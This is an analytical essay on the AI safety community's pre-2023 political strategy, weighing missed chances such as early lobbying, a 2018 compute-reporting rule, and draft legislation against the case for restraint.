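Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) criticizes the community more broadly for warning about AI before it had built a coalition that could act on the warning. For years its members talked mainly to researchers, executives and the officials they could reach directly. The article argues that industry lobbyists and populist politicians filled the space they left. A protest against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, although polls show that Americans dislike AI intensely.

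The article also suggests that a firebomb attack on Sam Altman's house in April 2026 may have been a foreseeable result of frightening people without giving them a political outlet. One attack is weak evidence for this, and polls and legislatures provide better evidence. A 2025 poll found that existential risk came last among worries about AI in every demographic group. Alex McCoy, who organises the left for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress would deal with AI one way or another, and that the organised groups that turned up would shape the law.

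Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes building a popular movement for AI safety. He thinks the field's best assets are its credibility with experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could ruin both. He also expects that a coalition that took up everybody's grievances would drop existential risk. Leicht is talking about the present, but his argument would have been stronger before ChatGPT. Few Americans were then angry about data centres, chatbots that talk to children, or language models taking their jobs, so there was little to build a coalition from.

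The academics who studied bias and other harms that AI was already causing were possible allies. Jan Kulveit recalled a discussion at FHI in about 2019 of the growing hostility between them and AI safety researchers. He thought there was a decent chance that it would explode once worries about AI became mainstream, so he proposed paying for each side to attend the other's conferences and writing papers that explained one side's concerns in the other's language. No one had time to do it. In 2023 Politico attacked the AI fellows in Congress, and the critics it quoted included Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who both worked on such harms. A few conference trips might not have won them over, but this is the clearest case of the community passing up an inexpensive opportunity that someone had noticed at the time.

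### Too few people, and the wrong ones

Kulveit did not regret the choice. Toby Ord was writing *The Precipice* at the time, and Kulveit thought, even in hindsight, that the book was clearly worth more than peace with the ethicists. By 2023 the UN Security Council was discussing AI, and he believed that some people in the room understood the danger because officials had read Ord. FHI had also begun designing a way to test messages about extinction and find ones that informed people without misleading them, but the work stalled for lack of staff. Kulveit said FHI had dozens of topics that each deserved a whole organisation but typically got about a fifth of one junior person's time.

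The field was small. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a 2023 forum post, put the number of full-time technical safety researchers at about 300, and far fewer people worked on governance. In the thread on unpreparedness, one commenter went through the careers of the best-known people, including Jason Matheny, the founder of CSET, and Kelsey Piper, who had been writing for Vox since 2018, and asked whether any of them could have done better. The alternative, the commenter suggested, was to ask computer scientists with no talent for talking to people to plan a media campaign.

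This is a good defence of those individuals. It works less well for the field's funders, because a foundation doesn't need computer scientists to lobby. Open Philanthropy had found $55 million for CSET before the center opened. Tax law limits what foundations can spend on lobbying, but individual donors could have hired a few lawyers and former congressional aides who knew nothing about alignment. But Flynn, Muehlhauser and the former pessimist all said nobody knew what such lobbyists should ask for. In 2023, Ras1513 was still asking whether any proposal had a chance.

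Flynn had recommended controls on chip exports by February 2020, and the American government imposed them in October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT was released. So even then, people close to the community could identify a measure and see the government adopt it. But the controls targeted a foreign rival, and such measures win support in Washington much more easily than limits on American companies. People who fear an AI race may also count the controls as a harm.

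Defenders of restraint also doubt that the early community would have been any good at politics. One LessWrong commenter joked that people around MIRI and CFAR had about one and a half standard deviations less political aptitude than average, but Flynn's defeat in Oregon suggests that the problem was real. In *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, a discussion from 2025, someone blamed rationalists' habits, arguing that they are supposed to say what is true even when it does harm socially, while politics requires leaving things out. Others disagreed, and said that simply telling politicians about the danger had worked surprisingly well whenever anyone tried it.

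Restraint may have helped preserve the community's honesty and credibility. Some members believed that people who spend their first years in the field persuading others come under pressure to exaggerate and stop thinking honestly about the problem. They also thought the community's long public record of worrying about AGI for unselfish reasons was very valuable once the world started asking whom to trust. One reply to Ras1513 disputed the idea that the community had failed. It argued that twenty years of groundwork had led top researchers to worry about extinction, newspapers to be sympathetic and the British government to pay for safety research. On that view, only people who wanted a strict international treaty, as Yudkowsky did, could call the result a failure.

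The community's groundwork in research and writing probably helped, since reporters and officials who wanted to understand the danger in 2023 had books to read and people to call. Officials could easily have reacted differently to ChatGPT, seeing a helpful, well-behaved product and concluding that AI was safe. But the community could have done some political preparation alongside the research and writing.

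### Did a conference create OpenAI?

The commenter who joked about political aptitude also feared that more outreach would have meant more events "like the Puerto Rico conference where OpenAI was founded". If a safety meeting really produced a company that sped up AI, that would be a strong warning that well-intentioned outreach can backfire.

OpenAI was founded after the conference, not at it. Future of Life Institute's *Our history* dates the conference to 2–5 January 2015, and the institute's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), a copy of the company's first public statement, dates from 11 December. The founders planned the company between those dates. Altman wrote to Elon Musk in May suggesting a Manhattan Project for AI, and the founders recruited researchers over the following months.

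A weaker link is plausible, since Musk and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, both attended the conference, and it may have brought them closer together or made the subject seem more urgent. But Musk was already recommending Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Transformer credits the book with partly motivating OpenAI's founding. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* argues more broadly that people who feared superintelligence inspired OpenAI and other leading companies to build it by spreading the belief that it was possible and supremely powerful. The essay warns that they are now teaching governments the same thing.

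The charge is fair when applied to the companies, but it is an odd argument for avoiding politics. The book and the conference were aimed at researchers, technologists and rich donors, the audience favoured by people who distrusted politics. The conference's organisers described its guests as leading AI builders and experts in economics, law and ethics. So the outreach that most plausibly sped up AI happened during the years of restraint and was largely consistent with that restraint. Legislators might not have responded as Musk and Altman did, since the history of American and Chinese policy suggests that they mostly respond to what AI can already do.

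The conference also led to some early policy advice, which nobody accuses of starting a race. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 A Year in Review*, the conference inspired a group of economists and business leaders, led by Erik Brynjolfsson of MIT, to publish an open letter on AI's effect on the economy, with specific policy suggestions.

### A reporting rule in 2018

In 2018, someone could have asked the American government to make companies report any unusually large training run. The request would have been modest and technically feasible. That May, OpenAI published an analysis showing that the computing power used in the largest runs had been doubling about every three and a half months. The largest run it covered, for DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, took roughly 1.6 × 10^23 operations, so anyone could have proposed a threshold of 10^23. President Biden's 2023 order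 set a threshold of 10^26 and relied on a law from 1950, so the government already had the legal power in 2018.

Some politicians would have listened. In 2018 California's legislature passed a nonbinding resolution endorsing the AI principles from FLI's Asilomar conference. The same year Congress set up the commission on AI that later recommended chip controls, and Matheny became a member. But in January 2020 the Trump administration's draft guidance told federal agencies to avoid rules that would needlessly hold back AI innovation, so the White House probably wouldn't have adopted even a light requirement. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought governments were so far behind that they had "no notion of *how* to regulate", and he wasn't sure they could, according to remarks collected in *Spicy takes about AI policy* (2022). A reporting rule might have helped them catch up if an agency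 had hired people who could understand the reports.

At first the government would have learned almost nothing from the rule. GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, would have crossed the threshold in 2020, but OpenAI described it in a public paper anyway. The rule would have become useful later, when companies became secretive. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March, so officials could have known about it seven months before the public and three months before the release of ChatGPT. They would also have had to raise the threshold, because by 2023 many ordinary models exceeded it. Learning when to raise it would have given them the sort of practice klevanoff had in mind in 2017.

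These dates and quantities are known, but it is conjecture that the government would have said yes, that anyone would have acted on a report about GPT-4, and that they would have acted to make the model safer. An official who read the report in 2022 might instead have wanted the Pentagon to have such a model.

### A lobbying group in 2017

A small advocacy group founded in 2017 would have been easy to afford. Five people at $200,000 a year each would have cost about $6 million by the end of 2022. The evidence about what they might have achieved comes mainly from groups that started later. At the pace of the Center for AI Policy, which began lobbying in 2023, they would have held about 1,200 meetings with congressional staff before ChatGPT was released. But aides change jobs often, and many of those they met early on would have left by the time Congress was interested.

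British politicians were much easier to reach and persuade than people in AI safety had expected. *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* reports that ControlAI, a campaign group with no political network, emailed members of both houses of Parliament, got 60 meetings, and persuaded 20 of the people it met to sign a statement about the risk of extinction. But by then the campaigners could mention ChatGPT, the Bletchley summit and Geoffrey Hinton. In 2017 they would have had only a philosopher's bestseller and some open letters, and a politician who signed would have looked eccentric.

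In the late 2010s, Cambridge students and the university's centre for existential risk helped set up a British parliamentary group for future generations, which encouraged politicians to think further ahead. The group did not get any law on advanced AI passed. It may have made some members of Parliament more receptive to concerns about AI safety in 2023, but the government had several other reasons to move quickly, including a prime minister who wanted to lead on the subject.

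A group in Washington would probably have failed in the same sense, and the case for founding it rests on the people it would have trained. By 2023 it might have had three or four lobbyists with six years' experience, some friendly staff on both sides of Congress and a good idea of which arguments failed to interest people. That would have been valuable then, because most of the community's Washington recruits were still junior. The possible harms are also guesses. The group might have made AI a partisan subject early, or persuaded a senator that America needed to build AGI first. It would also have been growing just as Sam Bankman-Fried was looking for political causes to fund, and might well have collapsed when his business did.

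### A bill ready for 2023

Ras1513's complaint suggests a more cautious alternative, in which people wrote legislation before 2022 and told no one outside the field until politicians asked. This would have avoided most of the dangers of early lobbying, such as drawing the military's attention or antagonizing AI companies.

Advocates with a finished bill would have had a brief chance to use it. Sam Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that the government should license powerful models, but OpenAI opposed California's much milder SB 1047 the next year. If senators had had a finished licensing bill at the May 2023 hearing, they could at least have asked Altman to support it. Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. If a bill had been ready when ChatGPT came out, he could have introduced it a year earlier, when fewer companies were prepared to fight it.

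On the other hand, drafts appeared fairly quickly once people wanted them. Muehlhauser published his 12 ideas in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT, and Jeff Alstott of RAND was circulating a detailed licensing plan the same month. Writing in advance would have saved months, but finding the allies needed to pass a bill would still have taken longer. A draft from 2019 might also have addressed the wrong problem. In the thread on unpreparedness, the reply about famous careers warned that such plans would go stale every couple of years, since nobody knew which arguments they would have to answer. The notes weeatquince wrote in 2019 were such a draft, and three years later weeatquince still firmly supported only the main proposal, the technology regulator.

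Even with years of notice, not everyone would have prepared. *Our current big stupid*, a LessWrong post written after the mood changed, criticizes the community for still having no plan for a world in which 40% of people shared its fears. The post recommends studying AI chip supply chains to learn how governments could control the chips as they control enriched uranium. Researchers had been doing that since about 2019 at CSET, one of the few places where the community had funded practical policy work early.

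### Judging with hindsight

A reader objected that Ras1513's question showed "massive hindsight bias", because many futures were possible and the community might have prepared for the wrong one. Ras1513 agreed and added a note to the post saying so. For fifteen years most people had cared far more about the economy and health care than about AGI, and there was little sign that this would change within a few months.

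But some people disagreed with the prevailing view before events supported them. In 2017 klevanoff warned that others would make AI policy if the strategists waited. A researcher who left MIRI around then says he has been telling colleagues ever since that ordinary people grasp the danger easily, judging by his conversations with Uber drivers and strangers at parties. In the spring of 2022 Grant Demaree argued that the community could win over politicians, because bloggers who read LessWrong had readers such as the economist Tyler Cowen, whom the author Malcolm Gladwell read every morning. Reaching famous readers is not the same as winning a majority in Congress, and Demaree did not predict ChatGPT. Still, these people were working from the same evidence as everyone else.

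It is fairer to judge preparation for policy work by what people believed at the time than by who turned out to be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five of the roughly 60 people in AI governance had worked on draft laws and political contacts, which reduced the field's other work by a twelfth, and that this preparation would make the whole field's work 50% more valuable if the public suddenly became interested. Preparing is then worthwhile if the chance of sudden interest is more than 1/12 ÷ 1/2 = 1/6, or about 17%. If plans go out of date so quickly that the job takes ten people, the chance has to be above 33%.

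The advocates of waiting thought there was a real chance of such a moment. Flynn wrote in 2017 that large numbers of people might have to mobilise in a very short time, and a year later Allan Dafoe also thought that time might be short. Neither gave a number, and both may have expected the decisive moment to come from inside a laboratory rather than from a free website. Still, their forecasts gave them a reason to have something written down beforehand.
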